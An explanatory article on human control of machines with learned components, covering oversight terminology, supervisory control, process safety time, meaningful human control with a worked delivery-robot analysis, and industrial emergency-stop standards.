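# Human control of engineered systems that contain AI components

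## What it means to control a system with learned components

For most of the history of automatic machines, engineers wrote the rules the machines followed. Many machines, vehicles, weapons and software services now contain a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data. This part is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. A training procedure tunes these values until the function gives acceptable outputs on a collection of examples, and nobody writes down the resulting rule. Human control of such a system means that people can still decide what it does and can stop it, and that someone has the recognised right to do so.

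Engineers, psychologists, lawyers and soldiers work on this problem, often using the same words with different meanings. Their answers appear in design frameworks, machine-stop standards, aircraft, driverless cars, European law, weapons, the theory of switching off an AI agent, and proposed shutdown laws for the most powerful AI systems. These eight cases are worth comparing because they differ widely in how quickly harm occurs and in how much anyone can prove beforehand about the learned component.

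### One machine and its vocabulary

A robot arm in a parcel depot is an example of a system with a learned component. A camera photographs a conveyor belt from above, a neural network turns each picture into a position for the gripper, and motor electronics move the arm there. The network is the learned component, and everything else follows rules that engineers wrote. An operator at a console starts the arm each morning, watches it and can stop it. If the depot recognises the operator's right to decide what the arm may do, the operator also has human authority over it.

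Human oversight is deliberate monitoring by people who can step in to prevent or reduce harm. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, summarising a research seminar, expect overseers to detect malfunctions and discriminatory decisions and to intervene. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a study of tutors who check a chatbot's conversations with students, defines an overseer as someone who "typically holds the authority" to influence the system. The word "typically" is realistic, because many people monitor automated systems without permission to intervene. The tutors in that study also read the conversations afterwards, too late to change answers students had already received.

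An intervention is any human action that changes what a running system does. The depot's operator might lower the arm's speed limit, correct a grip, or close off half the belt. A takeover transfers control from the system to a person or another controller, such as when the operator steers the arm with a joystick. A shutdown ends all or part of the system's operation by a planned procedure. For example, the arm might finish the current parcel, put it down, and lower itself before the power is cut.

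The shutdown should leave the arm in a safe state, a condition in which it can remain without causing harm. For the arm, this means standing still with its motors unpowered, but cutting power instantly could drop a 20-kilogram parcel held overhead if the gripper needs power to hold on. Schneider Electric's glossary quotes the process-industry definition, "State of the process when safety is achieved", which leaves the designer to specify that state. Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* gives stopping as the usual safe state for a spinning motor, except on an aeroplane in flight. Under international guidance for chemical plants and refineries, reprinted by the Bureau of Indian Standards in *Functional safety* (2008), designers should therefore specify which valves are open and which pumps run in the safe state, and the order of steps for reaching it.

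### Three senses of control

Inside the arm, a motor controller measures the angle of each joint many times a second, compares it with the target angle and adjusts the current. Engineers call this control. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, describes control in this sense as managing a system's behaviour to achieve a desired outcome despite disturbances, often in a feedback loop. No person takes part in the arm's loop, and even a perfectly tuned loop will move the arm precisely to the wrong place if the network supplies the wrong position.

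A supervisor's control is the power to intervene. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) models it as an outer loop around the task, in which overseers monitor the task, assess risks against the goals of oversight, and decide whether to intervene. One person can work in both this loop and the inner loop, where the task is done. A radiologist, for example, works in the inner loop when reading scans with a diagnostic system and in the outer loop when overriding a wrong output and reporting a pattern of errors. Tsamados and colleagues (2024) use "operational human control" in roughly this sense, to cover the decisions and actions by which operators keep a deployed AI system performing well, safe, ethical and lawful.

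Control can also mean the legal right to decide, which can exist without any machinery. One practitioner interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) worked on defence surveillance in a country whose law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions. That requirement rules out letting the system make such decisions, even under human supervision, however capable the technology is.

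A person can have control in one of these senses without having it in another. A cleaner standing beside the arm's stop button can halt the arm but has no say in how it runs, while a manager at head office decides how it runs but cannot reach the button before it hits someone. Writers on meaningful human control want the same people to have both power and responsibility, with a close enough connection to a system's actions to guide them and answer for them. If a promise of "human control" does not specify the sense, it may mean only that the motor is well tuned.

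### In, on and out of the loop

Another set of terms describes a person's role in a particular decision. In the parcel depot, an operator in the loop would approve each grip the network proposes before the arm acts. An operator on the loop would watch the arm grip by default and could stop or correct it. An operator out of the loop would leave the arm to run with nobody watching. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a person "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews overall performance without following individual decisions.

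*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) gives the on-the-loop arrangement an exact causal definition. A person is on the loop of a decision process if every default course of the process produces a decision, and at least one possible course includes an intervention by that person that prevents, modifies or overrides the decision or the process itself. On this account, a watcher who sees a good grip and does nothing still contributes, because they would have prevented a bad one. An operator who could never have acted in time is not on the loop, even if assigned to that role.

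*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a characteristic weakness in each arrangement. Approval of every decision is the strongest and slowest form of control, but when the volume rises, people begin to approve decisions without examining them. On-the-loop monitoring preserves speed but depends on sustained attention, which people are bad at maintaining. Over-the-loop review scales well but finds harm to individuals late. The design of software agents that plan and act across a long task rules out approval of each action, and a monitor needs some signal that separates bad actions from merely unusual ones.

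Practice is moving towards looser human control. Almost all the practitioners in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* treated human-in-the-loop control as today's default, and many expected a shift to human-on-the-loop. One from the energy industry wanted to start with people in the loop and "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew.

Different fields use "human in the loop" and related terms differently. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to separate origins: in aviation the person prevents unintended harm, in autonomous weapons the person authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning the person's feedback helps to train the model. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, draw the boundary differently. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley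 classify supervising and monitoring as *out-of-the-loop* performance. A lawyer would therefore describe the depot's operator as on the loop, while a human-factors researcher would describe the same operator as out of the loop.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that the loop metaphor hides both what people do and what their presence achieves, and that it lets writers present a system as favorably as possible. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military ethics, makes the milder criticism that many people who use the phrase never define which loop they mean. Naming the decision each time would address this second problem. The same operator may be in the loop for starting the shift, on the loop for each grip, and out of the loop for the current in the motors.

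### Supervisory control and levels of automation

Researchers have long studied the on-the-loop arrangement under the name supervisory control, and *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) still links the two. Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did much to develop the idea. The name comes from an analogy with managing staff, in which a supervisor gives general directives and subordinates turn them into detailed action and report back in summary.

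*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) distinguishes a strict meaning of supervisory control from a broad one. In the strict meaning, a person sets initial conditions for a computer, adjusts it from time to time and receives information from it, while the computer closes the feedback loop through sensors and motors. In the broad meaning, the computer may do no more than turn a command into detailed movements or raw data into a readable display. The parcel arm fits the strict meaning because it responds to new camera pictures between human commands.

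The supervisor's work has five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring, intervening and learning. The depot's operator plans the day's load, enters a speed limit, watches the arm and adjusts its settings slightly, stops it when parcels jam, and sets a different limit the next day. The operator makes small adjustments often, gives new instructions after an intervention less often, and uses lessons to revise plans least often. The simplest example in Sheridan and Hennessy is an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses "door open" to reverse the automatic closing.

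A supervisor of a complicated system cannot know everything happening in it, so each decision depends on what the displays show and how much the supervisor trusts them. Sheridan and Hennessy stress that behaviour depends on *perceived* trustworthiness, which may be too high or too low. A distrustful operator spends time checking low-level functions or does the job by hand. Sheridan and Hennessy also report an experiment in which relative novices handed a task to a computer algorithm despite readily available evidence that they could do it better and faster themselves.

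In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely operated underwater machines, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed a ten-level scale for how much the computer does. In the version that later writers usually reprint, the person does everything at level 1; at level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves; at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it; at level 7 the computer acts and then reports; and at level 10 it acts and ignores the person. Level 5 puts the person in the loop, and level 6 puts them on the loop. At level 7 the person can only limit what happens next, because the report comes after the action.

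A single level of automation is a crude description of a whole machine. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, apply levels separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The parcel arm could sense and move automatically while a person chose every grip. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also point out that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it. An operator who moves from gripping parcels to watching an arm has a different job and can fail at it in different ways.

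Shneiderman (2020) objects to the scale of automation levels because it implies that more automation means less human control. Shneiderman puts the two on separate axes and aims for a high degree of both, and quotes Sheridan's remark that readers had taken the levels more seriously than expected. The objection holds for decisions people can make in advance. An operator who sets speed limits and forbidden zones for a robot arm has plenty of control over it, even if the arm computes every grip unaided. But the trade-off remains for decisions someone must make while the arm is moving, because a person needs more time to decide than the automation does.

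### The engineering sequence and where learning strains it

Safety engineers normally work in a fixed order. *Functional safety* (2016), the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for safety systems in process plants, starts with hazard assessment, then moves to requirements based on the results, design, testing, validation, operation and later modification. For the depot, the hazard might be that the arm swings out and strikes someone in the walkway. A requirement would then be that when any part of the arm crosses the edge of the belt, it must stop moving within half a second.

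A control requirement is a testable statement of what people must be able to observe, decide, change or stop, and how fast. It needs figures, just as a requirement for equipment does. Guidance from the Bureau of Indian Standards offers as a model "close valve within 5 s" when the pressure in a named vessel reaches 100 bar, and warns that an instruction to shut off the steam is usually insufficient. Some heating duties need only a cut to below 10 per cent of flow within one minute, while other plants need a tight seal in seconds.

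Verification shows that a system meets its stated requirements, and validation shows that the requirements suit its actual use. Song and colleagues phrase these as the questions "did I build the system right?" and "did I build the right system?" An arm that reliably halts in half a second passes verification, but if workers routinely lean across the belt to free stuck parcels, the limit is in the wrong place and the design fails validation.

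A learned component makes this sequence harder to follow at the requirements stage. Engineers can write down the angle a joint should reach, but "find a good grip on any parcel" has no complete written specification, so they use thousands of example pictures instead. This leaves them little to verify the network against. They can test it on more pictures and count the errors, which gives an error rate for similar pictures but doesn't guarantee that the network will get the next one right.

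Inputs may also differ from the training data, as when a system trained on pictures of cardboard boxes later has to handle shiny plastic bags. Researchers call this distributional shift. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept that research on specification errors and distributional shift can establish particular failure modes, though it cannot by itself establish a probability of catastrophe. Plant engineers face a milder form of the problem. The Bureau of Indian Standards text cautions that good experience with a programmable controller running simple logic may mean little once the same controller performs complex calculations.

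Updates during operation cause difficulty because retraining the network on plastic bags can also alter how it handles cardboard. Process plants call a harmless swap a "replacement in kind", which Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017) describes as an exact duplicate or an approved substitution that requires no modification to the installed safety system. A retrained network may fit exactly into the old one's place in the software but behave differently, so a cautious engineer would verify it again.

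The reasons for a network's outputs are also hard to inspect. When a joint overshoots, an engineer can find the faulty line in the motor program, but a bad position picked by the network results from a great many tuned values. The Bureau of Indian Standards guidance gives three grounds for expecting few built-in faults in a device: well-defined failure modes, predictable behaviour under fault conditions, and enough failure data from the field. A neural network does poorly on the first two, and each update makes the existing field data less applicable.

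Engineers usually respond by placing the strict requirement outside the network. They add enforcement, meaning mechanisms that keep the running system within its limits whatever the learned component outputs. A common form is the run-time monitor, a separate and simpler component that triggers a fallback, such as braking, when the system is about to break a limit. The monitor should not share sensors with the component it checks. The same guidance describes a tank whose controller and safety trip share one level sensor. If the sensor fails and reads low, the controller opens the filling valve and the trip cannot detect the rising level. A monitor that shared the depot's camera with the network would have the same flaw, so the arm needs a separate scanner at the belt's edge. This approach works for hazards that engineers can state as a simple limit, but nobody has such a limit for "a grip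 that will crush the contents".

### Process safety time

A sound requirement and an alert operator help little if the harm occurs before anyone can intervene. Process safety time is the time between a dangerous fault and the harm it causes if nobody and nothing intervenes. According to Primatech, the 2016 process-industry standard defines it as the period from a failure in the process or its basic control system to the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. Analog Devices quotes a related standard, IEC 61508, which ends the period slightly earlier, at the deadline for completing the protective action.

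The Bureau of Indian Standards guidance states that when a safety system works continuously and is the only layer of protection, the interval between automatic fault checks plus the reaction time to reach a safe state should be less than the process safety time. Where people are involved, it helps to split this total into the times needed to detect the fault, decide what to do, act, and bring the machine to its safe state. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, from an association of industrial equipment users, adds that the response should be quick enough under worst-case conditions, so an operator's best reaction time under easy conditions is the wrong number to use.

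The clock starts at the fault, before anyone can see it. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) accordingly divides process safety time into the period before a measurement reaches its trip point and the period left for the response. Suppose the network outputs a wrong position and the arm swings towards a person 1.8 metres away. At 1.5 metres per second it arrives in 1.2 seconds, and the start of the swing looks normal. With invented but plausible figures, in seconds:

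| | Operator, full speed | Run-time monitor, full speed | Operator, half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing still looks normal | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Detect | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Decide | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| Act | 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.4 |
| Arm comes to rest | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | 1.9 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Process safety time | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

The table shows that at full speed the operator responds 0.7 seconds too late, a delay that no plausible amount of training would make up, while the monitor has half a second to spare. Halving the speed lets the operator respond in time, but with only 0.2 seconds to spare, which one glance at a phone would use up. The 2016 standard notes that process safety time is a property of the process only, so a better operator can respond faster but can't lengthen the time available without changing the machine or the way it runs.

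A plant that relies on a person for safety must therefore count that person as part of the safety equipment. Under the Bureau of Indian Standards guidance, if an operator's action is part of a safety function, everything the action requires is also part of it, including the alarm and the shutdown switch. Primatech reports that the 2016 edition also calls for a human reliability analysis, an estimate of how often people fail at the task, wherever a plant claims that an operator's action reduces a risk more than tenfold.

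## Turning meaningful human control into design requirements

A requirement that a robot arm must stop within half a second determines how quickly someone can stop it, but not whether the person at the console understands the arm or whether its behaviour reflects anything that person cares about. Philosophers and engineers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands have worked on these last two questions since the late 2010s. They took the phrase "meaningful human control" from the debate over autonomous weapons and tried to define it in enough detail for a design team to use.

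### The responsibility gap

Requirements for meaningful human control are meant to address blame as well as safety. A responsibility gap exists when a machine causes harm and nobody meets the usual conditions for being responsible, chiefly knowing what the machine would do and having control over it. Learned components make such gaps more likely because nobody wrote their rules or can easily read them.

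A responsibility gap can open without anyone behaving badly. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes programmers who know a system's limits well but assume that its users will make the moral decisions. The users, military commanders in this example, accept that these decisions are theirs but overestimate the system because they have had too little training. Responsibility requires both understanding the system and accepting the moral decisions as one's own, and no single person in the example does both.

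Later philosophers divided the responsibility gap into four, and *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) uses the same division. There may be nobody who is culpable, nobody who can explain the action to the people it affected, nobody who answers for it to the public, or nobody who feels bound to prevent the harm. Engineers can do the most about the last gap because it exists before any accident.

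### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza about when people are responsible for their own actions. In this theory, the process that leads to a person's action must respond to reasons, and it must be the person's own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a stranger in trouble outside and know that they ought to help, but be unable to leave the house because their decision process fails to respond to a reason they accept. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and from this they derive two conditions for the machine.

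The first condition is tracking. The system's behaviour must vary with the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and with the facts that bear on those reasons. Being right is not enough for this. A thermometer tracks temperature because the mercury would have stood somewhere else if the room had been colder. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven contrast this with a well-known image classifier that separated wolves from huskies without error until someone noticed that it was responding to snow in the background. To track wolves, it would have had to do three things:

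- label a wolf as a wolf;
- withhold that label from a husky, whether the husky stood in snow or on grass;
- still label a wolf as a wolf when the surroundings changed.

An image classifier that relied on snow to identify wolves would still score well on similar photographs, because snow and wolves appeared together in nearly all of them. A test for tracking therefore has to change one feature at a time and check whether the output changes when it should.

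The definition leaves open whose reasons count. They may belong to the user, the designer or a legislature, and a driverless car should obey traffic law even when its passenger doesn't want it to. A system can therefore be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends. The definition also implies that engineers can improve tracking without changing the software. A car that handles cyclists badly may track human reasons well enough on a road with a separate cycle lane.

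Near reasons can also conflict with more distant ones. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), which reworks the two conditions for software agents, points out that a system may follow the nearest reasons perfectly while failing to follow the more distant ones. A delivery robot that takes the quickest route follows the customer's reasons, but it fails to follow the city's if that route runs along a pavement the city wants kept clear for wheelchairs.

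The second condition is tracing, usually illustrated with a drunk driver. The driver may be in no state to be responsible at the moment of the crash, but responsibility traces back to the earlier decision to drink. With complex machines, it can trace back to other people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot who relies on an automatic collision-avoidance system. The pilot has a duty to check beforehand that the cockpit will allow the right action in an emergency, and the designers have a duty to make that check possible.

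Under their formal condition, at least one person involved in the system's design or use must be in a position to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. The programmers and commanders fail the condition because none of them satisfies both parts, even though between them they know everything necessary.

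### Four properties an engineer can check

Neither condition gives an engineer concrete steps to follow. Among the attempts to supply such steps, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) singles out the four "actionable properties" of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, who worked them out for automated vehicles and for software that scores job interviews.

Car makers already define an operational design domain, the set of roads, weather and traffic in which an automated driving system is built to work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues extend this to an explicit moral domain, which covers where the system ought to work as well as where it can. A hammer, for example, can be used to injure someone, but it ought to be used for driving nails. An engineer would look for a written list of permitted places, purposes and affected people, then try to push the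 system outside those limits and see whether anything stops it.

**Compatible representations.** People and machine each need a workable picture of the task, the surroundings and each other's limits. The dangerous case is a driver who believes the car is steering when its software assigns that job to the driver. Engineers could test operators' understanding by pausing recorded situations, asking them to predict what the system will do next, and counting the errors. The assumptions about people built into the machine, such as how quickly they react, also need to be checked against data.

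**Ability and authority to match responsibility.** The rule here is an ordering:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

People should have authority only over tasks they can perform, and should answer only for tasks they have authority over. A hiring manager who has the final say but in practice signs whatever list the software produces breaks the first part of this rule. For each duty assigned on paper, an engineer would ask what commands the person can give, what information they receive, and whether they have time to use both on a busy day.

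Meaningful human control requires links between machine actions and human decisions in both directions. In the forward direction, people who make morally important decisions know at the time that they will answer for the results. In the backward direction, investigators can readily find the human decisions behind any outcome. An engineer can test the backward link by picking a logged action at random and timing how long it takes to find the person who authorised it. Testing the forward link requires interviewing the people who make the decisions. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues concede that this property may be more demanding than the original tracing condition.

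They regard each property as a matter of degree, and all four together as necessary but not sufficient for meaningful human control. A system that completely lacks any one of them is not under such control. They don't say how much of each is enough and leave that to case-by-case analysis, so a design team still has to set its own thresholds.

### Who controls, when, and through what

The four properties describe a finished system better than they explain how to organise one. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) addresses organisation directly with nine principles drawn from work on defence, driving and healthcare. Two of them are tracking and tracing. Another separates people close to the machine's operation from distant ones, such as regulators and designers. Two more set the scope of the analysis, which should cover the whole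 system, including the institutions around it, and should serve both to design new systems and to evaluate existing ones. A further two require designers to involve a broad range of those affected and to state exactly how human and machine share the work. One deals with updating, which happens deliberately when a manufacturer issues new software or retrains users, and gradually as users or learning systems gain experience. The last is redundancy, which Calvert says the theory had lacked.

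Calvert places a remote supervisor on the border between close and distant control. The supervisor can immediately change what the machine does, but sees the scene only through a data link. This matters for any robot whose operator is in another building.

van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025), in *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, ask what each arrangement demands of the human mind. They describe five patterns. In real-time control, one person steers or supervises and needs an accurate grasp of the current situation, along with a reliable communications link. Distributed real-time control spreads that grasp over a team, whose members must then share what they know. Prior control drops the need for a link, because the person gives exact instructions hours ahead, but that person must foresee every morally important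 situation. Goal-based control replaces exact instructions with an aim, so the person must also understand how the system turns aims into actions. In human-machine teaming, people and machines coordinate as needed, and the people need well-founded trust in their machine partners. In 2025 the three researchers treated this last pattern as a goal for research.

Van Diggelen and colleagues give an example of how prior control fails. An operator plans a drone's low flight over a village and routes it around the sacred buildings. If the drone then meets an unforeseen funeral procession, the operator's control has lapsed, even though the drone follows its instructions perfectly. They therefore advise designers to move to a later pattern only for a compelling reason, such as a poor communications link or too many machines to steer. The later patterns need more sophisticated machines and make it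 harder to say who was responsible.

Software that generates text raises the same problem. Mao and colleagues propose a four-step method for finding oversight requirements and illustrate it with an assistant that reviews contracts in a law firm. The analyst first describes the system by how often people can intervene, how visible its reasoning is, and any special factor such as legal sensitivity. For the contract assistant, people can rarely intervene, little of the reasoning is visible, and legal sensitivity is high. In the second step, the analyst describes each person by their authority and how they interact with the system. A paralegal approves individual suggestions, and a senior lawyer monitors the process.

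In the third step, analysts pair the system with each role and look for a mismatch. The paralegal is formally accountable for suggestions whose reasoning is hidden, while the senior lawyer shares accountability that isn't clearly assigned to anyone. In the fourth step, analysts turn each mismatch into requirements. The assistant must show sources and confidence indicators for every revision and keep detailed logs. The paralegal must check the evidence before approving, and the senior lawyer must audit the logs periodically. A reference table of four system types and five roles lists twenty such mismatches to give analysts a starting point.

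Mao and colleagues tested the method with 24 people, 17 of them computer science students, using two invented medical-documentation tools. Participants rated it favourably against an ordinary requirements method, and expert raters gave its results higher average scores on six of seven quality measures. The evidence is thin, partly because every participant used the ordinary method first, so practice may explain some of the gain. The resulting requirements are also not testable. For example, one requires a check that a revision has "adequate" evidence but includes no figure that an inspector could enforce.

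### Working back from the harm

Systems-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, supplies some of that missing precision. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it on the premise that many accidents happen when every part is working but the commands and feedback between the parts are inadequate. This suits learned components, which can give a wrong output without breaking down, as the wolf classifier did.

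Analysts begin with *losses*, the outcomes that the people concerned refuse to accept. They next list *hazards*, states of the system that would lead to a loss under bad enough conditions. Then they draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who or what sends commands to what, and what feedback returns. For each command, they look for *unsafe control actions*, which take four forms: the controller fails to give a needed command, gives it when doing so is dangerous, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or ends it too soon or too late. Finally, they write *causal scenarios* that explain how each unsafe action could come about, and they set requirements that would prevent those scenarios.

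Mao and colleagues note that engineers have already used STPA to derive software safety requirements, but that safety engineering is meant to prevent dangerous behaviour, not unclear responsibility. Checking STPA's results against the four properties is one way to address both.

### A delivery robot, worked through

A hypothetical example is a knee-high robot that carries groceries along pavements at walking pace. A neural network labels people, vehicles and kerbs in its camera images, and a conventional planning program uses the labels to steer and brake. At each road the robot waits and sends a request to a remote operator, who handles several robots and approves or refuses the crossing.

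The losses are injury, damage to property, and a pavement user who cannot get past. Three hazards could lead to them: the robot may be in the path of a vehicle, it may move towards a person who is within its stopping distance, or it may block the way. Stopping removes the second hazard but can create the other two.

In the control structure, the city sets conditions for the company, the company sets routes and staffing, the operator sends commands to the planning program, and the program drives the motors. Video and location data travel back up. The network sits in the feedback path, so its mistakes reach the planner as false beliefs about the street. The operator's command to cross can go wrong in all four ways:

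| Unsafe control action | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The operator is busy, and the waiting robot stands on a kerb ramp | Blocked way |
| Given when dangerous | The operator approves while a car approaches | In a vehicle's path |
| Given at the wrong time | The operator approves a gap that closes before the command arrives | In a vehicle's path |
| Ended too soon | The operator cancels halfway, and the robot halts in the lane | In a vehicle's path |

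A competent operator might approve a crossing while a car is approaching for several reasons. A parked van might hide the car, so that the network labels the road clear and the operator accepts the label. This is automation bias if the video gave reason to doubt the label. The video might also be two seconds old with nothing on the screen to show the delay, or three robots might be waiting for an answer at once. The planner's own braking needs a scenario too. A network trained mostly on images of standing adults may not label a crouching child, and the planner then would not brake for the child.

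Six requirements block these scenarios. Their figures are invented, and a real team would set the stopping and takeover times from measurements.

1. **Operating area.** The robot enters only streets and hours on a list signed by named officials of the city and the company, which excludes roads with limits above 30 km/h and school entrances at opening and closing time. In 500 simulated requests to leave the area, it carries out none.
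2. **Independent braking.** A distance sensor separate from the cameras applies the brakes when any object comes within stopping distance, whatever the network outputs. The robot touches none of the dummies, some of them crouching, in 300 approaches.
3. **Crossing view.** The operator sees live video in both directions, its age, and any area hidden from the cameras. The system rejects an approval based on video more than half a second old.
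4. **Workload and refusal.** Each operator has at most one open request and at least ten seconds to answer it, and can refuse a crossing or withdraw a robot from service without a supervisor's consent. Testers confirm this in a simulated peak hour.
5. **Clearing the road.** If the operator cancels or the link fails during a crossing, the robot continues to the nearer kerb unless the braking sensor detects an obstacle. Wherever it waits, it keeps off kerb ramps and leaves 1.2 metres of pavement free. Testers cut the link at 50 points across the road.
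6. **Record.** Within an hour of an incident, the company can produce the video the operator saw and the names of the people who approved the crossing, the software version and the rules for that street. Each of them has passed a test on the network's known weaknesses and signed for their part.

| Requirement | Moral domain | Compatible representations | Ability and authority | Links to human decisions |
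|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating area | Covers | Leaves out | Leaves out | Partly |
| 2. Independent braking | Partly | Leaves out | Leaves out | Leaves out |
| 3. Crossing view | Leaves out | Partly | Partly | Leaves out |
| 4. Workload and refusal | Leaves out | Leaves out | Covers | Leaves out |
| 5. Clearing the road | Covers | Leaves out | Reduces | Leaves out |
| 6. Record | Leaves out | Partly | Leaves out | Covers |

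Under the fifth requirement, the operator can no longer stop the robot in the middle of a road. That is probably the right choice, but it removes the operator's authority for those seconds. By the ordering of ability, authority and responsibility, the operator should therefore not be held responsible for them. Responsibility should fall on the person who approved the rule, whose name is recorded under the sixth requirement.

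The requirements do the least to achieve compatible representations. They improve the operator's understanding of the robot but not the robot's representation of people. The network may detect a pedestrian without detecting the white cane that shows the pedestrian can't see the robot coming. Someone using STPA would have found this gap if the right loss had been listed at the start, which is a practical reason to follow Calvert's principle of involving a broad range of people. A team with no wheelchair user or blind person to consult might never have listed the third loss.

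### Vagueness, measurement and blame

Critics have long complained that meaningful human control is too vague to use. Merel Ekelhof, whom Calvert quotes, wrote that "abstract concepts are of little use if they ignore the operational context". Sympathetic philosophers also see problems, and Veluwenkamp's *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022) aims to resolve an ambiguity in the concept so that designers can use it. Calvert replies that the concept's breadth is a strength because it brings in people whom narrower ideas overlook. Breadth does have that advantage, but it won't help two teams who disagree about whether a particular robot passes. The delivery robot example suggests a better reply, that the concept becomes precise when someone applies it to named hazards. Even in that example, though, the analysts had to supply the 30 km/h limit because the philosophy didn't provide one.

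Missy Cummings, an engineer who studies human interaction with automation, has proposed replacing the aim of control with certification. She argues that because people make mistakes when they supervise machines, authorities should certify machines that do a task better than people and let them work. Calvert answers that certifying is itself a human role and belongs under tracing. Meaningful human control would still exclude a certified system if no single person both understands its limits and accepts responsibility for it, although a concept that absorbs rival proposals so easily risks becoming too broad to exclude anything.

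The complaint that nobody can measure tracking is stronger. Calvert admits that tracking is harder to capture than tracing, and leaves much of it to the technical design of each system. Researchers on automated driving have come closest to measuring it. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* combines data on drivers' behaviour with questionnaires and comments, though a driver's feeling of control is only indirect evidence that the car responds to the right reasons. Suryana and colleagues applied both conditions to interviews with 103 Tesla users. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) observes that their method locates failures but does not produce a compliance score.

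Engineers may be able to do no more than locate failures. Tests that change one morally relevant feature at a time, as with the husky in the snow, can show that a system fails to track a reason, but not that it tracks every reason. Even a test with no failures is limited evidence. A robot that hits a dummy in one of every hundred approaches, on average, still has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 approaches without hitting one.

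The last objection is that tracing will usually lead investigators to the most junior person in the chain. A remote operator who approved a crossing on a misleading picture is easy to blame, and is sometimes called a "moral crumple zone" after the part of a car that takes the impact. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist that tracing does much more than help to find someone to blame after an accident, because it also requires people who are able and motivated to prevent one. Where no such person exists, they conclude that there is a gap, not that the nearest employee is guilty. The ordering of ability, authority and responsibility gives the operator a more concrete defence. If the log shows three open requests and four seconds to decide, the company broke its own fourth requirement, and responsibility traces back to whoever set the staffing. No design method can make an employer or a court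 trace responsibility that far, but without the log the operator would have no evidence to show them.

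## Stopping a machine and taking it over: industrial standards and ISO/IEC TS 8200

The requirements for the delivery robot assume that a stop command will work. Factories and chemical plants had to guarantee this long before their machines contained neural networks. Most of their rules cover how a signal from a person or a sensor reaches the brake. These rules hardly depend on why the machine went wrong, so they also work well for machines with learned components.

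### The emergency stop

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets out the basic rules for emergency stops in *Safety of machinery* (2015), which engineers call ISO 13850. A single human action, usually pushing a red button, must trigger the stop. The stop function must work at all times and override everything else the machine is doing, but it must not impair other protective functions, such as releasing a trapped person. Once triggered, the stop stays in force until someone deliberately resets it. Restarting the machine then takes a separate command.

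Designers must also build the stop function so that nobody has to consider the consequences before pressing the button. In the parcel depot, if an abrupt stop would make the arm drop a parcel, the designer has to deal with that in advance, because a worker who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in the belt has no time to think about parcels. The stop must not create new hazards either, so a magnetic chuck, which holds a workpiece in place, may have to stay switched on while everything else stops.

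Each button has a span of control, the part of the machinery that it stops. This is normally the whole machine, but ISO allows smaller spans where stopping all the linked machinery could create hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily. Workers must then be able to tell which button stops what.

ISO classes the emergency stop as a complementary measure and forbids using it in place of guards and other safeguards. An emergency stop button on the console therefore doesn't justify leaving out the scanner at the edge of the belt.

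### Three ways of stopping

A machine can stop with or without power. IEC 60204-1, *Safety of machinery* (2016), the IEC standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three stop categories. Werner, Zilligen and colleagues explain these categories for electric motors in *Safe drive controls with frequency inverters* (2019), and Universal Robots' *Glossary* describes their effect on a robot arm.

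| Stop category | Power to the motors | Effect on a robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off immediately | Each joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its path |
| 1 | On while the machine brakes, then off | The arm slows along its path and loses power at standstill |
| 2 | On throughout | The arm slows and then stands still under power |

Category 2 suits pauses when the machine must hold its exact position, for example while a worker measures a part on a machine tool. According to the sensor maker wenglor's *Stop Category*, it is unsuitable for shutting a machine down when there is danger, which leaves categories 0 and 1 for emergencies.

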